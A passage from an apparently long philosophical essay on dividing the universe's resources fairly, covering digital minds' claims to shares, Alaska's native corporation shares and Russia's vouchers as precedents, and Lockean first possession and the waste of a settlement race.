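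Olsaretti makes the best critique of Parental Provision in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*. If only parents have to provide for the next generation, people without children owe it nothing and may use up as much of their own share as they like. An environmentalist who adopts the view to discourage large families therefore ends up excusing overconsumption by people without children. In space, the view implies that a childless owner could use up a galaxy for amusement without wronging anyone. Olsaretti thinks this abandons the idea that citizens share one another's fate.

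Olsaretti also argues that most of what people divide isn't a natural resource. Incomes and pensions come from an economy that would collapse if nobody raised children, so people without children can't complain that other people's families deprive them of something they would otherwise have had. This objection is weaker for galaxies. Olsaretti grants that the case for charging parents looks strong when the resource exists before anyone has children, and the stars are a very clear example. The objection is stronger for the probes and knowledge needed to reach them, which copied engineers might well produce.

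The stronger arguments therefore favor the charge for deliberate copies, provided that it comes with a rule against waste that binds everyone. The charge is less convincing for ordinary children, because human families grow too slowly to threaten anyone's share soon, and a modest reserve of galaxies could provide for their children for a long time.

### Whether AI systems should hold shares

The discussion so far has assumed that a digital mind counts as a person. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AI systems would have no morally relevant difference from humans and would deserve similar consideration. The fact that humans made them would not weaken their claim, and their makers would probably owe them more than they owe strangers, as parents do their children. Under a rule that charges a new person's share to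 the parent, a company that created such a mind would have to provide the mind's share.

Shulman and Bostrom examine several grounds for favouring humans and find problems with each. Humans might claim a special loyalty to their own species, but people have used similar claims to justify racial oppression. They might give priority to members of their own community, but an AI adviser or assistant could be more involved in someone's life than a human on the other side of the world. Or they might say that whoever has more power can bargain for a larger share, but this comes close to "might makes right" and would work against humans once the balance of power shifted.

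The strongest reason for caution is that people may not know which AI systems are persons. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, expects a period when an AI system might be a person or might fall far short of one. Granting such a system full rights would risk sacrificing human interests for something that has no interests, while refusing would risk gravely wronging a person. A single, permanent division of the stars would make either mistake very hard to undo. Holding back part of the endowment until people understood AI minds better would limit the damage.

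Even when it is clear who counts as a person, giving each person one share may be the wrong rule. Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind that runs at a hundredth of human speed, and so has a hundredth of the experiences in a year, should get a hundredth of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider the opposite case of "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more out of the same resources than humans do. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, though speed takes extra hardware, and their designers could free them from boredom and pain.

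A rule that gave resources to whoever benefited most would give everything to minds that benefit more than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism has this result, even if humanity dies out as a consequence. Equal shares avoid it because they ignore how much each holder benefits. Some protection of this kind is needed because benefit is easy to manufacture on some theories of well-being. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, an engineer could give a mind a good life by making its only wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

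*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two threats: a single mind with a very strong claim and a crowd of minds with ordinary ones. The distinction matters for choosing a rule because lineage shares or a charge to the parent can limit a crowd's claims, but they don't address a single mind that could do a million times more good with a galaxy than the galaxy's owner can. That mind's case for a larger share would be just as strong if the list of claimants were closed.

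Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total would be so large. The human share would be 2 million galaxies, or about 25 million stars for each of 8 billion people. For comfort, that may well be 90% as good as the 2.5 galaxies each person would get if humans kept everything, but for someone who wants to support as many lives as possible, it is only 0.01% as good.

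The compromise has a practical advantage over a single list because it fixes the human part before anyone is counted. Digital minds could then multiply without taking anything from humans, although they would still need a rule for dividing their own part. But the majority might later vote to take the human part too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest building digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They concede that manufacturing consent looks objectionable, as it would if parents genetically engineered a child to be obedient. They reply that the maker of a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and that a light preference for respecting humans need not cause it any inner conflict. This may be an adequate defence of a mind's design, but it is poor evidence that the division is fair, since the same method could make a mind content with no share at all.

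## Shares fixed on a date in Alaska and Russia

In 1971 the United States gave shares in land and money to every Alaska Native alive on one December day, and barred them from selling those shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state industry and let them sell at once. Both governments used a closed list of recipients. Alaska and Russia differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of banning sales, but both divisions were large and real, and people have had decades to see how they turned out.

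### The Alaska settlement

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act ended a long dispute over who owned Alaska. The state's Indigenous peoples gave up their claims in return for roughly 44 million acres and $962.5 million, according to the House Natural Resources Committee's *AK Tribal Roundtable Memo* (2022). Delegates of the Alaska Federation of Natives approved the bill by 511 votes to 56, as ANTHC's *Annotated ANCSA* (2019) records, and President Nixon signed it on 18 December 1971.

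According to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, people could enrol if they were alive on the date of signing and had at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry. By 1982 the regional lists held 78,717 names, so an even split would have given each person about 560 acres and $12,000.

The land and most of the money went to 12 regional corporations and about 200 village corporations, so nobody received a plot. Each person got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and those enrolled in a village usually got 100 more in that village's corporation.

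A thirteenth corporation served Natives living outside Alaska, and only those who had voted to create it became members. It received cash but no land, and it has been largely insolvent since 2007. One shareholder told GAO that it had paid two dividends in its history, totaling 61 cents a share. Its 4,426 original members can't move to another corporation unless Congress changes the law. Although they couldn't sell their shares, they still lost out because they had to make a permanent choice before anyone knew what the land would yield.

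### Revenue from unequal land

The twelve regions received similar amounts of cash per person but very different amounts of land. Doyon, in the interior, was entitled to about 1,350 acres per member, and Sealaska, in the southeast, to 37. Some regions also had oil or zinc. Section 7(i) of the act therefore requires each regional corporation to share 70% of its timber and mineral revenue among all twelve, in proportion to the number of people originally enrolled. The corporations fought over this rule in court during the 1970s and agreed in a 1982 settlement to share net revenue.

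If a region has *n* of the *N* people enrolled in the twelve regions and earns *R*, while all twelve together earn *T*, it ends up with

0.3*R* + 0.7*T* × *n*/*N*.

Arctic Slope, the oil-producing region in the far north, started with 3,738 of the 74,291 people. It would keep about $33.5 million of every $100 million of its own net revenue, or $9,000 per original member. The other eleven regions would get about $940 per member. The formula leaves a wide gap, but it gives everyone a share of the income from the richest land and still rewards the region that develops it. Owners of unequal galaxies could share their gains in the same way if they were close enough to send one another anything useful.

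The number of people in the section 7(i) formula never changes. The House Natural Resources Committee's *Comparative Print* (2026), which sets out the amended act, shows that issuing new shares does not affect the division under that section. Arctic Slope had tripled its membership to 11,090 by 2012, but its claim on the other regions' revenue stayed at 5%. A region that admits more people only splits its own part among more members. This is a lineage share held by a region, and it has removed any reason for regions to compete by enrolling newcomers.

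### What the ban on sales did

Congress originally banned sales of the shares for 20 years. As the ban neared its end, a Senate committee worried that many shareholders still had too little experience of corporate business, and that Native ownership could be lost if they sold. *Public Law 100-241* (1988) extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No corporation's shareholders had done so by 2012.

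The ban also stops shareholders from pledging their shares for a loan and creditors from seizing them in a bankruptcy. Shareholders may give shares to close relatives, such as children, nieces and brothers, or leave them by will. An heir who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one receives dividends but can't vote. The corporation for Cook Inlet, the region around Anchorage, has a special right to buy back its own shares. It must offer all its shareholders the same terms, and it may not buy from its directors, its officers or their immediate families.

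These rules kept the corporations in Native hands, as Congress intended, but the same number of shares paid far more in some corporations than in others. Over the ten years to 2010, 100 shares paid $550 in the lowest-paying regional corporation and about $60,000 in the highest-paying. At least two regional corporations went bankrupt in the early decades. Congress let the corporations sell their tax losses to profitable companies, which raised about $425 million in the 1980s. It later gave them advantages in bidding for federal contracts. Their survival is therefore partly due to outside help rather than the ban.

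Critics of the ban argue that it protects bad managers, because unhappy shareholders can't sell their shares. Without a market, there is also no share price to show how well a board is doing. Several shareholders told GAO that their stake in the corporation's assets meant little to them because they couldn't turn it into money. Members of a common pool of cosmic resources would face the same problem as Alaska's shareholders, but someone who owned a galaxy outright wouldn't depend on a board.

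### Alaskans born too late

A child born on 19 December 1971 got nothing unless a relative gave or left them shares. The Anchorage Daily News article *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Justin Gatten, a 37-year-old father of four who rented an ageing metal hut outside Utqiagvik, on Alaska's north coast. The local village corporation had received 340 square miles of land near the town and offered home sites to its original shareholders. Gatten had inherited ten shares but couldn't yet apply for a site.

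Amendments in 1988 and 1992 let shareholders vote to admit people born after the date and give each of them up to 100 new shares. Nine of the twelve regional corporations have done so. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Class C & D Enrollment* lists Arctic Slope (1990), NANA (1991), Doyon (1992), Sealaska (2007), Ahtna (2008) and Calista (2017). Bristol Bay, Chugach and Bering Straits itself voted to admit them in 2025. Aleut, Cook Inlet and Koniag remain closed to descendants. Village corporations have moved more slowly. By 2021, only about half a dozen of more than 150 had issued new shares, partly because small corporations struggle to afford the lawyers and actuaries they need for the process.

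Newcomers rarely get the same terms as the original shareholders. White's *A Tradition of Belonging* explains that their shares typically return to the corporation when they die, while original shares pass to heirs. Doyon gives a descendant 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18. Sealaska admits descendants only once they turn 18, and when it opened its list it gave elders 100 extra non-voting shares to protect their income. It also required one-quarter Native ancestry, a rule its shareholders later voted to drop, according to Native News Online. Chugach Alaska Corporation admits only the children of original shareholders and will stop after 100,000 descendant shares, enough for 2,000 people, according to its *Opening the Rolls*.

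The cost to existing owners depends on how many people join and how much each receives. If there are *S* original shares, and *n* newcomers get *d* shares each, the original shares' part of the corporation falls to

*S*/(*S* + *dn*).

The table applies this to the three corporations that voted in 2025, using their own forecasts or limits and 100 shares for each person originally enrolled.

| Corporation | Original shares | Shares per descendant | New shares | Original shares' part afterwards |
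|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol Bay | 540,000 | 20 | 240,000 | 69% |
| Chugach | 191,000 | 50 | up to 100,000 | 66% or more |
| Bering Straits | 633,000 | 50 | 830,000 | 43% |

Bristol Bay expects about 12,000 eligible descendants. Had it offered them 100 shares each, the original shares would have fallen to 31% of the total. Even with 20 each, if every share earned the same dividend, it would have to pay out 44% more in total to keep the old shareholders' income steady. Bering Straits has almost 8,300 shareholders and forecasts that the number may triple within five years. Its owners have voted for a plan that could leave the original shares in the minority if that happens.

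Not everyone who missed the date wants the list opened. Gerad Godfrey, born in 1972, grew up watching three older siblings collect dividends worth thousands of dollars, but he opposes new shares at Afognak, a village corporation. The original shareholders there went without early timber dividends so that the corporation could build a contracting business, which by 2021 paid about $20,000 a year on 100 shares. Because of that sacrifice, their claim rests on more than when they were born. Owners of a galaxy could make a similar claim if they had spent centuries developing it, but not if they had left it untouched.

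Opinion can change a great deal. Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024) reports polls in which support for admitting descendants rose from 27% in 1984 to 47% in 1994, 69% in 2014 and 72% in 2024. Jason Metrokin, the corporation's chief executive, says in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) that about 86% of the votes in 2025 were in favour.

This is encouraging evidence that people on a closed list will choose to share. But half of those polled in 2014 made their support conditional on keeping their dividends, and newcomers got a fifth of an original allotment after waiting 54 years. The new owners are also the shareholders' relatives. Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2025) appealed for votes by arguing that leaving young people "outside the circle" went against the values of family and belonging. That argument would do little for a stranger, or for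 an AI system with no ancestors on the list.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia began handing out vouchers in October 1992. Everyone born by the start of September that year, children included, could collect one for a fee of 25 roubles, and about 144 million of some 148 million people did. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, based on an old book value of state property divided by the population. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars. But consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 alone, and a voucher's market price ranged from roughly $4 to $20 before the programme ended in mid-1994.

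People could exchange their voucher for shares in a company, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Estimates vary, but holders probably sold between a quarter and a third of all vouchers and put a similar number into some 600 funds. Many of these funds paid their investors little or nothing, and some disappeared.

The government deliberately made vouchers tradable. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), the economists Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who had advised on the programme, defend this choice because poor people could sell a voucher for money they needed straight away, and investors could buy enough shares to hold managers to account. Alaska gave up both of these serious advantages with its ban.

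The problem was that the voucher auctions priced Russian industry so low. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny calculate that they valued all of it, including oil and gas, at less than $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen. Ignorance must have contributed, since few Russians had ever owned a share, and the same voucher bought far more stock in the gas company Gazprom in some provinces than in Moscow. Poverty did too, because people who had lost their savings to inflation couldn't wait years for a dividend. But the three economists put great weight on buyers' expectation that managers, workers and politicians would take whatever a company earned, so that the right to its profits wasn't worth paying much for.

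Why people sold their shares matters for the design of any later scheme. Better information would help a seller who didn't know what a share was worth, and a basic income would help one who needed money for food. But if shares were cheap because nobody trusted that owners' rights would be upheld, even a wealthy, well-informed person might have sold.

### How Russian ownership became concentrated

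The *LessWrong* essay on permanent inequality cites Russia's vouchers as a warning against letting people sell cosmic shares. The example supports this somewhat, but voucher sales explain only a modest part of what happened in Russia.

Managers and workers had the first claim on their own companies. In about three-quarters of firms, they chose a scheme that let them buy 51% of the voting shares at prices that inflation had made trivial. Public voucher auctions typically offered only about 30% of a company, so buyers who acquired a third of all vouchers and spent them at these auctions would have gained about a tenth of the shares in Russian industry. Managers also often bought their workers' shares or pressed them to sell, and a ban on trading vouchers wouldn't have prevented this.

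The most notorious transfers came after the vouchers had expired, and involved shares the state had kept rather than shares citizens had sold. In late 1995 the government borrowed from banks and put up its remaining stakes in large oil and metal companies as security. It never repaid the loans, so the lenders got the stakes. Banks that organised the auctions often won them through affiliates, with hardly any competition. A 45% stake in the oil company Yukos went for $159 million, and 51% of another, Sibneft, for about $100 million.

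The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) that this scheme's part in creating Russia's tycoons has been exaggerated, and that many of them made their fortunes in other ways. Overall, the evidence points more to insiders who controlled valuable companies before, during and after the division than to citizens who foolishly sold too early. Making vouchers inalienable would have protected some families from a bad bargain but done little about the insiders.

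Czechoslovakia is a useful check because its citizens couldn't sell their vouchers. From 1992, adults paid about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, for a book of points that they could use to bid for shares. Most people didn't know which companies to choose. The businessman Viktor Kožený set up funds called Harvard, which had no connection with the university, and promised to pay back ten times the price of the book within a year. Other funds made rival offers, and in the first round citizens entrusted about 70% of their points to funds. Managers of several funds, including Kožený's, then drained the assets, a practice so common that Czechs called it "tunnelling".

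So a ban on selling vouchers didn't keep control of industry spread among the public. People passed control to fund managers without selling anything, and the managers did the damage. The same could happen in the pools that would make a lottery for galaxies less risky. A pool of a million ticket-holders needs somebody to run it, and its members need a way to remove that person and to take their galaxies elsewhere.

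### Where galaxies are different

Alaska's list of shareholders has become less restrictive over time, largely because shareholders die. Parents divide their holdings among several children, and the average Bristol Bay shareholder now has about 45 shares. By 2024, about 60% of the corporation's shareholders had received their shares as gifts or inheritances, and the corporation thinks this helps explain the growing support for newcomers. If the original owners had lived for a billion years, most voters would still be people who had benefited from the original cutoff date.

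Long lives would also undermine the limit on dilution that comes from reissuing shares when their holders die. Suppose a corporation admits 100 people a year, and each holds shares for 60 years, then dies and returns them for the next generation. The number of newcomers with shares levels off at 6,000. If nobody dies, it reaches 100,000 after a thousand years and keeps growing. Shares that expire after a fixed term would solve this, but every owner would eventually have to give up a galaxy. The alternative is to set aside a reserve for latecomers before the first division, when nobody yet has a holding to defend.

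AI advisers would weaken one argument for a ban on selling shares. Congress extended Alaska's ban amid concern that many shareholders lacked business experience, and a competent adviser could make up for that. It could explain what a galaxy might support, compare offers and spot a fund like Kožený's. But it would have to serve the owner, not a buyer or the company that built it. Even then, it couldn't tell people what they will want in ten thousand years, and it wouldn't protect descendants who have no say in the sale. A long waiting period would address some of these problems and restrict owners less than a permanent ban.

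Galaxies also have no managers already in place, so an equal division could start without insiders. In Russia, directors knew their factories and could divert the profits long before any outsider arrived with a voucher. Insiders might still appear soon after galaxies were divided, because owners would depend on whoever built the probes, kept the register of titles and guarded the settlements. At first, that would probably mean the controllers of AI. Whoever ran these services could favour themselves, as the Russian banks did when they organised auctions and won them.

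Congress had authority over Alaska's shareholders and could correct its own mistakes, as it did when it extended the ban on sales and let corporations admit people born after the cutoff date. The people who lost most from the original design, such as the members of the thirteenth corporation, are still asking Congress for help. In space, there may be no authority that can make such corrections once probes have left for galaxies that later messages can't reach.

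## Locke's argument for first possession and the race it invites

Alaska and Russia could divide property among the people on a list because each had a government to keep the list and enforce it. First possession requires no list or government, and people may end up with it because they haven't agreed on another rule. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), Forethought considers it reasonably likely that "seizers keepers" will decide who gets the resources of space, meaning that the first country or company to seize them keeps them indefinitely.

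### From acorns to farmland

The classic defence of first possession is in chapter V of Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke assumes that God gave the world to everyone in common, and asks how one person could come to own part of it without everyone else's consent.

Locke begins with self-ownership, the idea that people own their bodies and therefore the work their bodies do. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes that work with the acorns and so makes them private property. Locke argues that the gathering must create the title, because it would be odd if the acorns became the gatherer's only when they were boiled or digested. He adds that the gatherer could not have needed everyone's permission, since anyone who waited for it would have starved.

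Land works the same way. People own as much land as they till and plant, within two limits. First, they may not take more than they can use before it spoils. If grass rots inside someone's fence, that land is open to others again. Second, they must respect the proviso and leave enough for everyone else, as someone drinking from a river does. Locke thought that farmers usually did more than the proviso required. He reckoned that ten farmed acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who encloses ten in effect gives ninety back to mankind.

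Two of Locke's premises fail in space. He expected people's first holdings to be small because nobody could work more than a little land. (Money later allowed larger ones, since people could sell their surplus for gold, which doesn't spoil.) Machines that build copies of themselves have no such limit, and one small probe could in time bring a whole galaxy into use. His point about starvation also fails, since nobody needs a distant galaxy to stay alive, and the endowment shrinks slowly enough to allow long negotiations.

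### What a probe would come to own

If a company's probe landed on a planet in an untouched galaxy and started building copies of itself, the company could presumably claim the results of its machines' work, since Locke treats turf that his servant has cut as his own. But if the AI aboard were a person, it would own its labour as a human does, and the company would need some agreement with it.

It is much less clear how far the claim would extend. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars would own that plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. He notes that someone who builds a fence would presumably own only the fence and the ground beneath it, which suggests that a ring of probes around a galaxy wouldn't give its owner the stars inside. He also asks why mixing labour with a thing should transfer ownership at all,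 since someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't come to own the sea. And if labour matters because it makes things more valuable, perhaps the worker should get only the added value.

On the narrowest answer, the company would own a small patch of ground at first and gain the rest of the galaxy as its machines spread. A rival that landed later on the far side could claim everything it reached first. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a race within a galaxy of that size would last tens of thousands of years. On the broadest answer, whoever landed first anywhere would own everything.

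Locke's hunting example raises the question of when ownership begins. He observes that, by custom, a hare belongs to whoever is chasing it, even before the catch. If sending a probe toward a galaxy counts as chasing it, a company could own the galaxy for a billion years before the probe arrived. Under that rule, one company could acquire every reachable galaxy in an afternoon on Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest launch schedule.

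The rule against spoilage would limit such claims. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, so an owner who left most of a galaxy unused would lose their claim to that part. But the rule would also favour people who build, because someone who wanted to keep a galaxy wild couldn't own it. Locke himself regarded land in America that its inhabitants didn't farm as waste, still open to others.

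Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, would drop the labour requirement and let people publicly claim whatever unowned things they specify. This settles the boundaries of a claim, but it also lets someone claim a galaxy just by naming it. How much anyone could own would then depend on what they have to leave for others.

### How much a taker must leave

Read strictly, Locke's proviso may forbid anyone to own part of a limited supply permanently. Nozick explains why by working backward from Z, the first person to find nothing left. Y, who took the last piece, left Z worse off and so had no right to take it. But then X, who came before Y, took the last piece that anyone could rightly take, and so left Y worse off. The same reasoning rules out every earlier taking, back to that of A, the first taker.

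Nozick avoids this problem by weakening Locke's condition. Someone who takes a thing doesn't have to leave anything for others to own, as long as nobody ends up worse off than if the thing had stayed open for all to use. The taker can compensate anyone who would otherwise be worse off. A company that took one galaxy out of 20 billion would easily meet this condition, because nobody on Earth was using that galaxy.

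However, Nozick's own examples suggest the company's title might not be permanent. He imagines someone who finds a medicinal substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so Nozick suggests limiting the finder's rights, perhaps by restricting who can inherit the substance. Companies don't die, so a fixed term would suit them better than a limit on inheritance. If a rival would have reached the galaxy 50 years later, the company's title might last about 50 years.

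The proviso also binds owners after they have taken something. Someone who owns one water hole among many may charge whatever people will pay, but not if all the others dry up. No one may buy up all the drinkable water, either. A company that acquired galaxies one at a time would therefore face limits if it came to hold the last usable stars that other people could reach.

Left-libertarians such as Steiner propose a stricter rule, which requires takers to leave an equally valuable share for everyone else. Vallentyne also describes Michael Otsuka's version, which requires takers to leave enough for everyone to have an equally good opportunity for wellbeing, so people with worse prospects get larger shares. The table applies each version to a single company.

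| Proviso | May one company take a galaxy? | May it take all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Nozick's | Yes, perhaps for a limited time | Only if it compensates anyone who would otherwise have used them |
| Steiner's | Yes, within its owners' equal shares | Only if it pays everyone else for their shares |
| Otsuka's | Yes, but fortunate owners may take less | Only if it pays everyone else, with more for the worst off |

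Steiner's version would allow each owner of the company at most about 2.4 galaxies. If probes could travel at only half the speed of light, 71 owners would have to pool their shares to take a single galaxy. Otsuka's version would give smaller shares to digital minds that need very little energy to live well, whereas the utilitarian rule would give such minds everything.

All the versions except the first depend on payment. Vallentyne thinks that on any plausible proviso, people could keep more than their share if they paid others the competitive value of the excess. At the estimated price of $250 to $25,000 per galaxy, a company could satisfy Steiner's version by paying every person on Earth between about $610 and $61,000, and would then own the reachable universe. A single payment would be a bad deal for the public if galaxies later became far more valuable. Vallentyne also allows for regular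 rent, which could rise with the galaxies' value.

This leaves open how many people the taker must provide for. In *Institution of Property*, Schmidtz considers a taking easier to defend if it also leaves enough for later generations. Including every generation over billions of years would reduce an equal share to almost nothing, unless parents had to provide for their own children.

### Cohen's objection and a libertarian reply

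Nozick compares how people fare after someone takes a thing with how they would have fared if it had stayed open to all. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objects that this comparison leaves out too much. In his example, two people, A and B, live off the same unowned land. Suppose each gets 10 bushels of wheat a year. A then takes all the land, organises the work, pays B 11 bushels and keeps 19. Nozick's proviso permits this because B has gained a bushel.

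But B could have taken the land first, and would then have had the 19. Perhaps B held back out of consideration for A. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served" that rewards A for being more ruthless. If B were the better organiser, both might have done better if B had taken the land, with, say, 20 bushels for A and 25 for B. A's title would still pass Nozick's test, even if A had B do all the organising.

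The objection applies to AI. A company that took every galaxy and paid everyone a small dividend might leave nobody worse off than if space had stayed empty. People could still complain that a more careful company, or a joint public project, would have given them much more.

Cohen also questions the assumption that unowned things are free for anyone to take. If everyone jointly owned the world from the start, A would need B's agreement to take any of it, just as one co-owner of a house can't fence off a third of it without asking the other. B could then bargain for a better deal.

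Tristan Rogers gives a libertarian reply in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*. Rogers argues that joint ownership would make self-ownership meaningless, because people can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, and would need everyone's permission to use it. Cohen makes the same point about joint ownership, but adds that workers without property depend on capitalists in much the same way. Rogers answers that joint ownership always has this effect, while private property has it only in Cohen's odd case, in which one of two people owns everything.

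That is a good reply for ordinary economies, where workers can choose between many employers. It is less reassuring for space, where the danger is that one company will own everything. Joint ownership of distant galaxies would also limit people's freedom very little, since they could still use the Earth without anyone's permission.

Cohen acknowledges a weakness in his own argument. Under any economic system, somebody is worse off than they would have been under another. If people may compare a taking with every reasonable alternative, no system passes the test. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* reaches a similarly sweeping result by comparing each taking with a world in which the taker never existed. In that world somebody else could have used the company's galaxy, so the company can't own it.

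Rogers draws the opposite lesson and defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that there should be no proviso at all. One argument for this view, which Vallentyne discusses in *On Original Appropriation* (2007), is that if a thing belongs to nobody, there are no grounds for attaching conditions to taking it. But when someone takes a thing and shuts others out, they lose the freedom to use it themselves, and Vallentyne doesn't find it plausible that a taker may always remove that freedom. A proviso based on equal shares avoids both extremes, because takers can satisfy it and it doesn't depend on who moved first.

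### What a race would waste

Whatever the proviso, a rule that rewards whoever arrives first gives people a reason to hurry. Economists estimate the cost with a simple model of a contest, associated with Gordon Tullock. Suppose that *n* equally strong rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and that each one's chance of winning equals its part of the total spending. A rival that spends *x*, when all of them together spend *X*, can expect to gain

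*Vx*/*X* − *x*.

Spending one more dollar raises the expected prize by *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² dollars, so a rival keeps spending until this falls to one. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so *X* = *nx*. Each therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and all of them together spend

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two rivals in a race use up half of the prize, and ten use up 90%. Each of the ten can expect a net gain of only 1% of the prize, whereas an equal division would give each 10%. Equal rivals do *n* times better by dividing the prize than by racing for it, where *n* is the number of rivals. That gives AI companies of similar strength a selfish reason to agree on a division in advance.

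The waste could be even greater where a tiny lead is enough to win. If the biggest spender always wins, even two equal rivals will together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. But some of the spending may be useful, since engines that a company develops for the race will still work afterwards.

The American frontier may be an example of such waste. David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, cites an argument by the economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill that homesteading used up a large part of the value of US land, because settlers could win a plot by moving there before it was worth farming. Suppose a plot will yield $1,000 in profit once a railway arrives in ten years, and loses its settler $200 a year until then. Someone will be willing to settle the plot five years early, and the losses will cancel out the profit. Friedman has some reservations about the argument,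 but the incentive to settle early is clear.

A race into space couldn't waste much of the endowment at first, because rivals could use up only the resources they already held. The sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars, so using it up would waste almost none of the total. The risk of waste grows once settlers hold many stars and can use each one to fuel the next jump.

The economist Robin Hanson models this frontier in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Settlers reach a new place, stay for a while to build, launch seeds towards other places, and repeat. Hanson argues that we can predict how the leading settlers will behave without knowing what most settlers want, because selection determines who leads. Settlers who stay to build a pleasant society, or who save fuel, fall behind. After enough jumps, the settlers at the frontier are those who stay, launch and fly in whatever way spreads fastest.

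Near the speed of light, even a small increase in speed takes a lot more energy. Over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, a probe at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about 9 million years before one at 99%, but needs 3.5 times as much energy. Going up to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves only another 900,000 years. Arriving slightly earlier after such a long trip is worth very little to humanity as a whole, but it could decide which of two rival settlers gets the galaxy.

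The race depends on galaxies going to whoever arrives first. If people assigned them before departure and everyone respected the assignment, nobody would gain anything by hurrying. But selection would also favour any settlers who broke the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it at the frontier.

### How a lead could become permanent

Competition for space might be over long before anyone reached another galaxy. One company or country could already dominate the Earth when large-scale settlement began. If none did, rivals would next compete for the sun's energy, and they would race for other stars only if that contest also had no clear winner.

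Forethought worries most about the resources of the solar system. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever collected it first could outgrow every rival without attacking them, and so turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent one.

Suppose solar collectors power the building of more collectors, and their number doubles every year. A rival that starts five years late will have 1/32 as many as the leader while both keep growing at that rate. When the space around the sun is full, the leader will hold 97% of it. If the number doubles every month, a delay of five months has the same effect. The leader could also place collectors closer to the sun, where they would shade everyone else's. Friedman suggests treating a slice of the sun's output as property, so that an owner could complain about such shading.

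Unequal rivals waste less than equal ones. In Tullock's model, if a weaker rival has to spend *c* times as much as a stronger one for the same effect, the stronger rival wins with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). Together, the two spend a fraction 2*c*/(1 + *c*)² of the prize's value.

| Leader's cost advantage | Leader's chance of winning | Part of the prize spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 18% |
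| 99 to 1 | 99% | 2% |

First possession therefore tends either to waste the prize's value on a race or to give the prize to one winner. The race wastes little only when one rival is so far ahead that the others barely try.

Forethought mainly suggests delaying the race. Governments could restrict large claims in space, perhaps under an agreement that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international approval for travel beyond the solar system. That requirement might meet little resistance now, while hardly anyone expects to make the trip, and it could be added to treaties that already limit national claims.

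### The case for letting the first arrival keep it

First possession is attractive because it is easy to administer. Nobody has to count persons or decide which AI systems qualify, and a mind can't gain a galaxy just by copying itself. People who want more resources must do something with them. Those who control the most advanced AI would also probably accept the rule, since it requires no sacrifice from them.

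Friedman argues that property gives owners a reason to produce things and look after them, and that when a thing is scarce, trade tends to move it to whoever values it most. The drawbacks are that somebody has to enforce the owner's rights, and other people must find the owner and strike a deal before they can use the thing. He thinks property makes good sense for an asteroid that people have hollowed out to live in, because most of its value comes from their work. It might even make sense to give an untouched asteroid to whoever lands on it, as with a mining claim, since the explorer may have gone to some trouble to find out what it contains.

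He also explains how such rights could survive without government. A settlement on an asteroid can dig in and throw rocks at intruders, so it is easier to defend than to seize. Owners can also gain a reputation for fighting over every claim, as Britain did when it went to war for the Falkland Islands at a cost greater than the islands were worth. This works only if everyone knows who owns what, and "we were here first" is an easy rule for neighbours to recognise. Locke was less hopeful, because he thought property was very insecure without a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to enforce the judge's decisions.

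Latecomers may also gain from what the first arrivals build. David Schmidtz, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), points out that people today live far better than the settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607. He argues that the first takers began the process of creating resources and that those who came later got most of the benefits. Kogelmann's *Enough and as Good* (2018) supports this view with a formal model. On plausible assumptions, the model shows that a right-libertarian proviso serves the aims of left-libertarians better than their own proviso does.

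Most of those benefits reach latecomers through trade, but the owners of distant galaxies could trade little with one another. They could share discoveries by radio, but they couldn't supply food, energy or jobs. Schmidtz's argument is therefore much stronger for the solar system, where goods can move and people can change employers, than for distant galaxies.

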